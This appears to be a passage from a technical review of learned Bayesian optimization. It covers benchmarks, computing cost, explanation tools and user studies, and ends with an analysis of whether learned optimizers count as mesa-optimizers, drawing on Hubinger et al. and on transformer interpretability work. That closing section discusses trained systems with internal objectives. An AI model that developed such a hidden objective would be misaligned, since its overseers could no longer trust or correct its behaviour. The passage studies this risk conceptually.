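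The result also depends on what the network trained on. A version trained only on GP draws beat EI narrowly on final regret, lost to EI on average regret, and lost to UCB. The network had a clear advantage only when trained on the varied prior, which consists mostly of functions that a standard GP models badly.

One explanation, supported by another experiment, is that the network learned when to distrust the GP's predictions. Geminiani and Klein took 600 situations from optimization runs, each with 512 candidates, and checked how often each method picked the true best one. IQS-BO without a surrogate did so in 26% of cases, compared with about 18% for estimating the same probabilities by sampling from the standard GP. When the researchers chose the best-fitting of ten kernels at each step, the sampling method matched IQS-BO but needed about 50 times as much computation per query. All three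 methods used the same criterion, the probability that a candidate is the best, but their predictions differed in quality. The gain therefore seems to come more from a better model than from a better rule.

The choice of candidate points also affects results. Geminiani and Klein compared the hand-written rules, using IQS-BO's candidate sets, with their standard GP method, which searches the continuous space with gradients. EI, PI, UCB and Thompson sampling each beat the standard method in most runs. The network beat it in 79% of runs and UCB about as often, although the network had the lowest average final regret. A user could therefore get much of IQS-BO's gain over ordinary GP optimization by adopting its sampler and its way of filling each pair, without the network.

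Against complete systems, the record is mixed in ways that depend on the training prior and the problem:

- **Three variables.** With the varied prior, IQS-BO beat the standard GP method in 77% to 80% of runs. With the GP-based prior, the figure fell to between 65% and 70%. Against TabPFN combined with EI, the corresponding figures were 67% to 71% and 50% to 55%, so the GP-trained version was about level with it.
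- **Small amounts of data.** From 20 starting results, the standard GP method had the best average rank on average regret in the group that included the GP-trained networks, at 3.9 against 4.1 for IQS-BO.
- **Four variables.** From 10 starting results, the standard GP method ranked best on final regret in the same group, at 3.5 against 4.2 for IQS-BO.

Geminiani and Klein attribute the closer results in four dimensions partly to two of the five problems, which suit GPs. One consists of functions drawn from a GP. The other is a simulated chemical reaction with a smooth response and an optimum in a corner of the search space, which a gradient search reaches exactly. The GP method also did better on Rosenbrock, a function shaped like a long, smooth valley. Many real processes have smooth responses, so a laboratory could easily have a problem of this kind.

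### Many variables and large batches

Geminiani and Klein also tested IQS-BO on ten problems with 20, 50, 100 and 200 variables. Each run started with 200 results and ended after 700 evaluations, and they repeated it 20 times. They compared it with an up-to-date baseline, a GP using LogEI and the length-scale prior that Hvarfner and colleagues designed for many variables. The table shows the mean final regret as a fraction of the average regret at the start.

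| Method | 20 variables | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQS-BO | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.195 | 0.229 |
| IQS-BO with TabPFN as surrogate | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| TabPFN with EI | 0.092 | 0.147 | 0.182 | 0.227 |
| GP with LogEI | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| TuRBO | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.301 | 0.412 |

IQS-BO had about half the GP's regret with 20 variables and a smaller lead with 200. But expected improvement (EI), a hand-written rule, had the lowest mean regret with up to 100 variables when it used TabPFN's predictions and IQS-BO's candidate sampler.

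The second and third rows come close to another controlled test, because both methods use the same TabPFN surrogate and differ mainly in whether a trained network or EI chooses the next point. The network had a better average rank at every size, for example 2.09 against 3.43 with 20 variables, but EI had lower mean regret at every size except 200. Geminiani and Klein attribute EI's lower mean to a single function, Michalewicz. Its true optimum is unknown at these sizes, so they measured regret against the best value found in any run. On this evidence, a network usually does slightly better than EI and sometimes does much worse.

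The trained network has a clearer advantage when batches are large. On seven problems with three variables, each method started with 40 results and continued to 200 evaluations in batches of 10, 20 or 50. IQS-BO covered more than 90% of the distance from the starting value to the optimum at every batch size. The standard GP method covered about 87% with batches of 10 and about 80% with batches of 50. The GP method chooses all the points in a batch by maximizing one joint score, which gets harder as the batch grows. The network is trained for a particular batch size and picks one point at a time.

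IQS-BO's advantage over other methods again shrank with a stronger surrogate. On ten problems with 50 variables, TabPFN with EI covered slightly more of the distance than IQS-BO, though IQS-BO did best on more individual problems than any standard method.

### Computing time

Speed is one of IQS-BO's clearest advantages. With 30 results and three variables, it took 0.02 seconds to propose two inputs, compared with 0.23 seconds for the GP method and 6.8 seconds for PFNs4BO, which still has to maximize an acquisition function. The differences grow with problem size. With 50 variables and batches of 10, choosing all the inputs for a run took IQS-BO about 9 seconds, TabPFN with EI about 12 minutes, and the GP method about 18 minutes.

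The size of such speed-ups depends heavily on how researchers time the competing method. On two-variable problems, Meindl and colleagues report 0.37 seconds per evaluation for ZeroShotOpt and 31 seconds for a GP with LogEI. With 20 variables, the times are 5.6 and 88 seconds. But in the tests of Volpp and colleagues, EI took 0.13 seconds for a whole run of 30 evaluations on a two-variable function, or about 0.004 seconds per evaluation. The two times for a hand-written rule on a GP differ by a factor of about 7,000, but neither is wrong, because Volpp and colleagues kept the GP's settings fixed and the hardware and software also differed. ZeroShotOpt would have no speed advantage over the GP in IQS-BO's tests, which took 0.23 seconds for two inputs.

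A learned rule can also be slower than the one it replaces. MetaBO took about 0.6 seconds per run on the same function, more than four times as long as EI, because it still uses a GP and adds a neural network. TAF took between 13 and 120 seconds, depending on how many earlier tasks it stored.

Any time saved must also make up for the time spent on training. With batches of 10 and three variables, IQS-BO saves about 54 seconds per run compared with the GP method, so a user would need about 180 runs to recover even the shortest training time of 2.7 hours. A company that tunes simulators all day would reach that number quickly, but a laboratory with slow experiments might never reach it.

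### Testing other people's methods

The settings researchers choose for competing methods can unintentionally put those methods at a disadvantage. In Geminiani and Klein's tests, for example, ZeroShotOpt ran for 70 to 100 evaluations, including the starting results, although its training runs had at most 50. IQS-BO with the varied prior beat it in 78% of runs with 70 evaluations, 89% with 80, and 93% with 100. ZeroShotOpt's code also doesn't support batches, so the researchers had to decide how it would choose two inputs at a time. They disclose all of this and made these choices using a separate set of functions, but the 93% figure is still a poor guide to how the methods compare within 50 evaluations.

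The same problem affects NAP, the transformer by Maraval and colleagues, which normally trains on earlier tasks from the search space where it will be used. Geminiani and Klein's test problems have no earlier tasks, so they trained NAP on general GP functions, and IQS-BO beat it in 84% to 93% of runs. That comparison is useful to someone without earlier data but of little use to someone who has it, which is the case NAP was designed for.

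Their comparison with FIBO looks fairer, although they had to write their own version because no public code existed. Where the FIBO paper left a choice open, they picked the option that favored FIBO. On functions from FIBO's training prior, their version covered 90% of the distance to the optimum in 58 evaluations, while the FIBO paper reported 93% after 200.

IQS-BO was not tested against MetaBO or FunBO, so there is no direct comparison of the three approaches. Results from separate papers can't substitute for one, because the papers differ in the number of initial observations, how they set the GP's length-scales, and how they measure success.

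### Better models with a simple rule

Some researchers have found large gains while keeping a hand-written selection rule. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues (2026) studied 61 tasks involving proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, all based on established experimental benchmarks. They used scientific foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on data such as protein sequences, to turn each candidate into a list of numbers. They then trained a surrogate to predict experimental results from those numbers.

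Neural surrogates combined with Thompson sampling consistently did better than GP surrogates. The best were ensembles, groups of networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty, and networks that represent uncertainty only in their last layer. Thompson sampling needs no training, so for this kind of problem a laboratory may gain more from a better description of its molecules and a better surrogate than from a learned selection rule. IQS-BO's results are consistent with this, since its advantage over the same criterion computed from a GP disappeared once the GP's kernel fitted the problem well.

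Chaudhry and colleagues also found that smaller batches reached the best results sooner and recovered more of the top candidates with the same total number of experiments. A method that handles batches of 50 well is therefore mainly useful when running experiments in parallel saves a lot of time.

Their study is a workshop paper, and its tasks come from existing data sets, so the program probably chose among candidates already measured. A real campaign can propose molecules that nobody has made, and the surrogate's predictions for those may be less reliable. They report beating GP surrogates, a language model that predicts from examples in its prompt, and a generative model steered toward good candidates. None of these is a learned selection rule like MetaBO's, so the study leaves open whether training the rule would help further once the surrogate is good.

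## Explaining recommendations to scientists

Suppose a program suggests candidate B as a chemist's next experiment. She could ask for an explanation of the prediction (why the model predicts a result of about 0.8), the choice (why the program ranks B above candidate A even though B will probably fall short of the current best of 1.0), or the whole search (which regions look promising so far and which settings matter).

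The explanation a scientist needs depends on her job. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert point out in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that experts who calibrate engines or align lasers usually receive the results after the run ends, then fine-tune the machine by hand. They need to know which settings to adjust and how far. Researchers in drug discovery or materials science follow the search while it runs and must choose the next experiment. They also have knowledge that isn't in the model, such as that a solvent breaks down when hot, and a useful explanation lets them check the suggestion against that knowledge.

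### Dividing a score among the input variables

ShapleyBO, a method by Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, explains the choice. It uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the input variables and the payoff is the acquisition score of the suggested input. For any set S of variables, let v(S) be the average score when those variables have their suggested values and the others vary over the search space. With p variables, the share of variable j is:

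φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out j. In words, the program sets the variables to their suggested values one at a time, records how much the score changes when it sets j, and averages that change over all possible orders. The shares add up to the difference between the suggested input's score and the average score.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) is a sum of two terms, so its shares split in the same way:

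φ_j(UCB) = φ_j(μ) + β φ_j(σ)

Suppose the inputs are temperature and pressure, and the GP makes these average predictions:

| Variables set to B's values | Average μ | Average σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pressure | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Setting the temperature to B's value raises the mean by 0.5 if it is set before the pressure and by 0.7 if it is set after, so temperature's share of the mean is the average, 0.6. Pressure's share is 0. For the standard deviation, the shares are −0.1 for temperature and 0.3 for pressure. With β = 2, temperature contributes 0.4 to the score and pressure contributes 0.6, which add up to the difference between B's score of 2.0 and the average of 1.0. The program chose B's temperature because it predicts good results there, and B's pressure because it has little data there. A chemist who knows from an older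 project that this pressure ruins the product now has a specific reason to reject B.

Rodemann and colleagues tested the method on a bowl-shaped function of four variables that gets steeper from the first variable to the fourth, and the contributions grew in that order, as expected. With a multiplier of 10, uncertainty mattered most early in the run and predicted value mattered most later. Computing the contributions exactly takes four averages for two variables but more than a million for 20, so the software has to estimate them by sampling. MCML (2025), a machine learning center in Munich that took part in the work, lists larger numbers of parameters and more complex functions as open challenges.

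The researchers used simulated people to test whether Shapley values lead to better decisions. They took data from 15 volunteers who had compared settings of a back exosuit, a soft wearable device that helps with lifting, and used each volunteer's answers to build a function that stood in for that person's true preferences. A second optimizer acted as the human, replacing a suggestion if the ratio between the two settings' shares of the predicted value was very different from its usual ratio.

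Over 40 simulated runs of 10 evaluations, this team beat the optimizer alone, the simulated human alone, and two teams with other rules for stepping in. It did so for all 15 volunteers, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10. This is evidence that Shapley values help to identify suggestions worth overruling, but it is little evidence of whether a person would use them well, because nobody read an explanation. The simulated human also started with 90 data points, and the optimizer with three. When the researchers drastically cut the simulated human's data, every team did worse than the optimizer alone. CISPA, a German research center where Rodemann works, describes user studies as the next step.

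### Rules and curves that describe the search

TNTRules, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, explains the whole search with if-then rules:

1. It draws inputs at random from the whole search space, because the run's own data cluster around the best results.
2. It asks the GP for a mean and a standard deviation at each input.
3. It groups similar inputs into clusters, and stops merging clusters when the predicted means inside one would vary too much.
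4. It turns each cluster into a rule. The "if" part gives the lowest and highest value of each variable in the cluster, and the "then" part gives the range of predicted results, extended by two standard deviations on either side.
5. It ranks the rules, for example by how much of the space they cover, and drops the weakest.

An engineer might learn that a temperature between 60 and 70 and a pressure between 2 and 3 should give a result between 0.9 and 1.3, and that a third setting needs no adjustment. The method can also find separate rules around several local optima, which is useful if the best optimum turns out to be impractical.

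A rule's ranges form a box, but the good region may not be box-shaped. If high temperatures work only with low pressures, and low temperatures only with high pressures, a single cluster along that diagonal produces a box that also includes high temperature with high pressure. Chakraborty and colleagues found that TNTRules scored better than three other rule-based methods on measures of explanation quality, such as agreement with the model, across five test functions and two model-tuning problems. These measures assume that the GP approximates the real system well.

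None of the five steps in TNTRules uses the acquisition function. Given the same GP, a laboratory would get the same rules whether it used expected improvement (EI) or UCB to choose the next experiment, so TNTRules can't explain why the program recommends B over A.

Partial dependence plots have the same limitation. Each plot shows the model's average prediction as one variable changes and the others vary over their ranges. In model tuning, a plot might show average accuracy for each learning rate. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, warn that these plots can be misleading after Bayesian optimization, because the run concentrates on promising regions. The average for a good learning rate includes untried combinations with other settings, where a GP's prediction falls back toward its prior mean, so the plot can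 make that learning rate look mediocre. The paper proposes dividing the space into regions and drawing a separate plot for each, which makes the plots more reliable in the promising regions.

### Letting an expert choose between two candidates

*Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) presents CoExBO, a system that has the expert choose which of two candidates to test. One comes from ordinary UCB, and the other comes from UCB applied to a combination of the GP and a second model trained on the expert's earlier comparisons.

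The screen shows maps of both models for the two most important variables, and Shapley values for each candidate's mean, standard deviation and UCB score. In the published settings, the expert's preferences make up at most half of the combined mean by the 10th round and at most about 6% by the 40th. The second candidate therefore moves toward the first. Adachi and colleagues prove that bad advice does no harm in the long run, although it can slow the early rounds.

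After each experiment, the system gives the probability that the expert chose the better candidate. Nobody tested the other candidate, so this probability comes from the updated GP. An expert who treats it as a grade is therefore partly learning to agree with the GP.

In tests with simulated experts, CoExBO beat its competitors on four of five test functions. Four battery researchers then used it to look for highly conductive electrolytes, first in a familiar mixture and then in one that was new to all of them. Their choices sped up the search even without explanations. With explanations, they chose the better candidate more often and the search was faster still. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but this is one of the few tests in which specialists made decisions about a scientific problem.

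The four experts also reacted very differently. One relied heavily on the program's suggestions at first, while another kept trusting their own preferences even after the GP had improved. Adachi and colleagues noticed that the experts tended to expect the surrogate and its explanations to reveal the whole scientific process. A Shapley value for a lithium salt describes how that salt affects the output of a GP fitted to a few dozen results, and the real chemistry may differ.

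### What people did with explanations

A much larger study tested TNTRules explanations on 213 people recruited online. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked them to adjust six settings on a simulated egg-cooking machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. The machine started from an optimizer's recommendation that contained deliberate errors, and participants had five attempts per egg. Everyone first cooked three eggs without explanations, then three with explanations presented as a bar chart, rules, or sentences written by GPT-4.

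| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Average trials needed | 2.39 | 1.47 to 1.72, depending on format |
| "I understood the recommendations" (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Total score on a trust questionnaire | 58.6 | 61.2 |

Explanations improved both performance and trust, but performance improved much more. The eggs without explanations always came first, so some of the gain could come from practice, although the researchers varied the eggs to prevent this.

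The explanations also contained hints about the answer. For the ostrich egg, the recommendation gave a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, an egg temperature of 32 and a yolk temperature of 63, while the correct values were 0.7, 34 and 62. The explanation identified these as the settings to change and gave ranges of 0.6–0.7, 32–34 and 61–62, all of which included the correct values. A participant could use these ranges without understanding the optimizer. The study is good evidence that accurate tuning ranges help people, but weaker evidence that insight into Bayesian optimization helps them.

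Participants who stayed within the suggested ranges produced 56% of the successful results, and Chakraborty and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance. However, all the explanations were accurate, so following them was sensible, and a test for over-reliance would need to include some wrong ones.

The format made no significant difference. GPT-4's sentences did no better than a bar chart, but GPT-4 only reworded the ranges, and the researchers checked its output by hand. *xInv* (2025) used generated text to describe a whole optimization run. Fifty participants rated how well each description matched pictures of a run, and they rated the run it described higher than a decoy. Readers can thus recognize a run from its description, but the survey did not test whether the text helps anyone decide what to do next.

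A study that measures only satisfaction can miss whether an explanation helps people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which studied a different kind of task, gave some participants explanations with practical guidance, some "placebic" explanations with no real content, and some no explanation. Average errors in the final test were 2.52, 3.05 and 2.87 respectively, so the placebic explanations were, if anything, worse than none. Yet satisfaction with the practice round did not differ significantly among the groups.

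Reports from applied work suggest that practitioners want less detail than the tools provide. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts skipped the breakdown by variable and went straight to the recommendation, so the researchers opened the explanation with one sentence on what to do, left out the raw Shapley values, and rounded 166.8 bar to 165. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 36 users of an automated machine learning system, in which only the machine learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process.

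*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that fusion researchers compared the attributions for suggested laser pulses with known physics before accepting or overriding the suggestions. The system shows attributions from two methods, Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. The paper presents disagreements between the two as complementary perspectives, but they could also mean that at least one attribution is misleading for that pulse. A physicist who picks the more plausible one may just be confirming a prior belief.

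### The same tools on a learned rule

These tools need different things from the system they explain, so not all of them work with a learned rule. MetaBO's network receives a GP's predictions, while NAP and the surrogate-free version of IQS-BO take past results directly as input.

| Tool | MetaBO | Networks that read the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for the total score | Works | Works |
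| Split into predicted value and uncertainty | No exact split | No such inputs to divide |
| TNTRules and partial dependence plots | Describe the GP, not the network | Need a separate prediction of results, which NAP has and IQS-BO lacks |
| CoExBO's choice between two candidates | Works, but its maps describe the GP | Needs an added model for the maps |

Rodemann and colleagues correctly note that Shapley values work with any acquisition function, but not every function splits cleanly into a contribution from the mean and one from the standard deviation. Under UCB with β = 2, moving from candidate A to candidate B lowers the score by 0.3 through the lower mean and raises it by 1.0 through the higher standard deviation, whichever changes first. EI isn't a sum of two such terms, so the order matters. The lower mean reduces EI by 0.107 if the mean changes first and by 0.140 if it changes second.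 Averaging the two orders gives −0.124 for the mean and +0.168 for the standard deviation, which is a usable summary but hides how strongly the two interact.

MetaBO's score is harder to explain because the network receives the candidate's location as well as the GP's mean and standard deviation, and for a given dataset the location determines both. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, the software would have to raise the standard deviation while holding the location and the data fixed. The GP would never produce that combination, so the network was not trained on it, and its score there may be unrelated to its normal behaviour.

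Attributions also explain the score, while the choice depends only on which input scores highest. EI and its logarithm always choose the same input, but in the step from A to B, the standard deviation's effect is 1.36 times the mean's under EI and 1.12 times under the logarithm. Users of a written formula can at least agree on which version to explain. A trained network's scores have no natural scale, so two networks that make identical choices could have quite different explanations.

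### Checking an explanation from outside

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the choice. For a learned rule, anyone who can run the network can partly test this by changing its inputs and seeing how the choice changes. For example, a chemist could check whether the program would still suggest this experiment if yesterday's result had been 10% lower. IQS-BO takes about 0.02 seconds per proposal on small problems, so an auditor could try 1,000 altered records in about 20 seconds, provided the candidate set stays the same each time.

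Such a test would work well on Rhino-2, where MetaBO follows a first result of −0.25 at 0.2 with a query at 0.75. The GP is uncertain at 0.75 because it has no data nearby, but this doesn't explain the choice in terms of UCB. The GP is even less certain at 1.0 and predicts a slightly higher mean there, so UCB would choose 1.0. If an auditor changes the first result to −0.35, the trained rule should query 0.65 instead. Repeating this with other values would show that the second query is always the first result plus one. Dividing the score into exploration and exploitation would not have produced this short, accurate explanation.

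Another approach is to fit a simple rule to the network's choices, as Geminiani and Klein did when they summarized IQS-BO with a single weight on uncertainty. The rule should come with its agreement rate, the share of new situations in which it picks the same input as the network. Even at 90% agreement, the rule would get about six choices wrong in a run of 60 evaluations. Those are likely to be the surprising choices, which a chemist is most likely to ask about.

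An auditor can read a rule written as code. For a neural network's choice, a language model could write a fluent justification, but if it sees only the suggested input and the GP's predictions, its explanation can't be more faithful than those predictions allow. Its claims about the network would need the same tests as a fitted rule. GPT-4's reworded egg instructions passed a much easier check, a comparison with a short list of ranges.

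These tests measure only behaviour, so two networks could respond identically to every altered record even if one looks up a stored pattern and the other compares possible outcomes. The difference rarely matters to a chemist deciding whether to run an experiment, as long as the tests cover situations like hers. It matters more on an unfamiliar problem, where the two networks could choose differently.

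## Whether learned optimizers are mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that itself searches for good options. In several of the main designs for learned black-box optimizers, the search runs in ordinary code outside the network, although these optimizers look like literal mesa-optimizers because training produced them and their job is to optimize.

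### The definition and the argument

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it optimizes is the base objective. If the trained model is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

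*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by how it works internally, whatever its effects. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, the name "black-box optimizer" describes what a network is for without specifying how it works.

The argument that learned black-box optimizers are mesa-optimizers needs three premises:

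- An optimization process produced the network.
- The network searches through options when it is in use.
- It ranks those options by an objective represented inside it.

The premise about training is true of every learned acquisition function, but also of every image classifier, so the argument depends on the search and the objective. Standard Bayesian optimization has both, since its software searches for the input with the highest expected improvement (EI), an explicit objective. It is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote both the formula and the search.

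It is also unclear whether the term is meant for such systems. Hubinger and colleagues set aside what they call meta-optimization, in which the training task is itself to produce a good optimizer, and focus on optimization that appears because it helps with some other task. But they name two meta-learning projects as the closest existing research to producing mesa-optimizers. In both, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network that, by their own account, ran its own learning procedure on each new task. The recurrent network of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, which outputs each query directly, is much like these. It seems better to ask the structural question of every design, whatever its training task.

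### Where each design searches

| System | What the learned part outputs | What picks the next input |
|---|---|---|
| MetaBO | A score for one candidate | Hand-written code that finds the highest score |
| IQS-BO | A score for one candidate | Hand-written code that finds the highest score |
| FIBO | A possible location of the maximum | The network |
| RIBBO | A probability distribution over inputs | A random draw from that distribution |
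| Recurrent network of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues | The next input | The network |
| FunBO | A position on the candidate list | The last step of the discovered program |

MetaBO's network scores each candidate without information about the others, so it cannot compare them. Volpp and colleagues note that, at test time, the rest of the loop is the same as in classical Bayesian optimization.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest designs like this, in which hand-written code optimizes a learned objective, as a way to reduce the pressure on a network to learn its own search. However, they also use the word mesa-optimizer for a learned reward predictor combined with a hard-coded search. By that usage, MetaBO's network and its surrounding code together form a mesa-optimizer, because they search through candidates using a learned objective, but the network alone is not one. Only the score is opaque,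 and an engineer can read, restrict or replace the hand-written search.

IQS-BO's network also scores each candidate without reference to the others. In an ordinary transformer, each input element can draw on the others through a mechanism called attention, but Geminiani and Klein restricted attention so that past results draw on each other, while each candidate draws only on the past results. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power by how many times a process halves the space of options. Picking one of 512 candidates takes nine halvings, but code outside the network does the picking. The network still has to work out what the past results imply about the function, and if it runs any optimization internally, it probably does so in that step.

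FIBO has no candidate list and no final maximization, so any search must take place inside the network. Its layers might carry out a search for the peak, or the network might have learned to map the data directly to likely locations. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that FIBO is equivalent to Thompson sampling concerns only the outputs, so it is consistent with either possibility.

RIBBO also produces inputs directly, but its training can penalize a firm choice between options. It outputs a normal distribution for each input variable. Suppose that, for a given record, the optimizers it imitates chose 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A network that compared the two values and committed to 0.2 would have a much larger loss whenever the recorded choice was 0.8. Training would therefore push it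 toward the wider distribution, which often leads to queries that none of the imitated optimizers would have made. The regret labels may reduce the problem by separating good runs from bad ones.

RIBBO's objective is unusually easy to see because Song and colleagues give the network a target regret as an input. But a network can respond to the target without comparing candidate points by how well they would meet it.

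FunBO does its computationally intensive search before deployment, and the resulting program only scores the candidates and picks one. Taken literally, the definition of a mesa-optimizer fits this program better than any of the networks, because an optimization process produced it, it goes through a list of options, and its objective is written in the code. But the program inherited its selection step from starting code that people wrote. The evolutionary search could alter that step too, as in the AdaBoost function, which usually picks the candidate with the second-highest score. Since a few lines of Python can meet the literal definition, meeting it isn't alarming by itself.

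*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes a language-model agent that works on the optimization problem and sometimes builds its own Gaussian process (GP) and acquisition function. The paper takes this as a sign that capable agents turn to surrogates when surrogates help. On functions drawn from a GP, an agent with a ready-made surrogate substantially outperformed one with only a command line at every number of variables tested. The agent that builds its own surrogate searches at run time, but it does so with code it wrote, which an auditor could read.

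### Whether training would favor an internal search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to produce search when stored rules are not enough. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it does not need to search. Chess has far too many positions to store an answer for each. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same argument and extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. If so, networks trained to imitate optimizers can become mesa-optimizers just as networks trained with rewards can.

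A toy model by Hubinger and colleagues expresses the trade-off in a formula. Let P be the total optimization power that training can apply, N the number of different tasks, x the power that the network applies to each task at run time, and f(x) the cost of training a network that can do this. Each task then receives:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose f(x) = 50x, where f(x) is the amount of optimization training must give up to produce a model that does x units of search at run time. With 10 tasks, each unit of run-time search adds 1 unit of optimization per task and takes away 5, so training does better to store rules. With 1,000 tasks, each unit still adds 1 but takes away only 0.05, so training does better to produce a model that searches.

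The formula assumes that every task needs a completely different policy, and the paper calls many of its assumptions questionable. IQS-BO's training draws a new function for every example, but the number of functions greatly overstates N, because the same formulas give the right prediction for every function drawn from a given GP. On the Rhino-2 functions, a single short rule is enough without any search, because the peak always lies at the first result plus one.

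When a model uses far more computation in training than in use, Hubinger and colleagues expect training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. IQS-BO's shortest training run takes nearly half a million times as long as one proposal on a small problem. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that memory makes search easier to learn, because a network can spread the calculation over several steps. By that reasoning, the recurrent network of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, which has such a memory, is more likely to have learned to search than a transformer that starts afresh at each step.

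These arguments concern only what training would reward. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it might never reach a search algorithm that does not help until most of it is in place.

### Optimization found inside transformers

The best direct evidence comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), which trained transformers to predict the next value in a sequence. In the simplest case, each value is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus some noise. Each sequence uses a new random matrix, so a network can't predict well by memorizing one and has to work out the matrix from the values it has seen.

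Their hypothesis was that the network fits a small linear model Φ to the sequence as it goes, by reducing the squared error:

L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖next value − Φ × current value‖²

In the sequence 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, each number is half the one before. If Φ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves Φ to 0.1 × (1.0 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 0.25. The prediction for the next number is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A second step would raise Φ to 0.375, and further steps would bring it closer to its correct value of 0.5.

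Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of a simplified transformer, with linear attention, can do exactly this. The prediction 0.125 is a weighted sum of the values that followed each earlier one, with larger weights for earlier values more similar to the current one, and a linear attention layer computes sums of this type. They then looked for the algorithm in networks that ordinary training had produced:

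- **One layer.** The trained network's error settled at the error of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size and starting model, and its weights had the predicted pattern.
- **Six layers.** An expression with 16 numbers per attention unit, replacing 3,200 weights, reproduced the trained network almost exactly. The researchers found it hard to interpret as gradient descent, so they turned to indirect tests.
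- **Standard transformers.** With more data, the error of networks with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as it does for three and seven steps of their proposed algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to match the networks.

The indirect tests used probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state. Probes could read the next value more accurately from later layers, but this is weak evidence because any network that builds up its answer gradually would show the same pattern. Probes could also read an intermediate quantity that the proposed algorithm needs, which is more specific evidence.

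The most persuasive result may be a mistake that the theory explains. On a different task, predicting answers from a list of question-and-answer pairs of numbers, the trained networks' error rose briefly, then fell as the list grew. Their first layer joins each value to the one before it, so it also wrongly joins each answer to the next, unrelated question. An ordinary least-squares program that made the same wrong pairs had the same early rise in error.

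Even so, von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a "concrete toy model" and call for more work outside this setting. The sequences are synthetic, the networks are small, and least squares is known to solve most of the tasks. The optimization they found also searches over models that explain the data, whereas a selection policy would have to search over experiments to perform. If IQS-BO's transformer contained the same algorithm, it would be fitting an internal surrogate, much as GP software fits a kernel, and code outside the network would still choose the experiment.

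### Follow-ups and competing explanations

Later work has examined when training leads to this algorithm. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer converges to performing one step of gradient descent if the training data meet a certain condition. The resulting network recovers the true distribution of the data only under a stronger condition. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that much of the earlier theory shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

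*MesaNet* (2025) applies the finding by building a least-squares solver into the layers of a language model. The resulting model had the best or second-best average score on tests of recalling information from the input, in every model setting. This shows that a built-in solver can be useful, but it isn't evidence that ordinary language models develop one. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises the question of whether the gradient-descent account applies to pretrained models at all.

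*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) found a different mechanism in small transformers trained on two tasks whose correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. The transformers matched those probabilities very closely. After experiments that switched off parts of the networks and examined their internal states, the paper concludes that the first layer lays out the possible hypotheses and later layers eliminate the ones that don't fit. On one task, a network trained on sequences of 20 steps also worked on sequences of 30 and 50, with its error growing smoothly, which suggests a general procedure rather than a memorized one. On Rhino-2, elimination would need only the first result, which rules out every peak height but one.

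Gradient descent and elimination are hard to tell apart from a network's outputs. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reviews evidence that gradient descent can approximate the Bayesian answer, and some researchers think that transformers with more capacity look Bayesian because they can take more gradient descent steps. In the linear sequences above, the Bayesian and regularized least-squares answers are the same, so networks that had learned either method perfectly would make the same predictions.

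Work on prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), the family that includes IQS-BO, is more recent. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) notes that theorists have shown how a transformer given the kernel could make GP predictions, but that nobody had read a kernel out of a trained PFN. The paper therefore applies probes and interventions to small PFNs trained on GP draws and to large pretrained ones.

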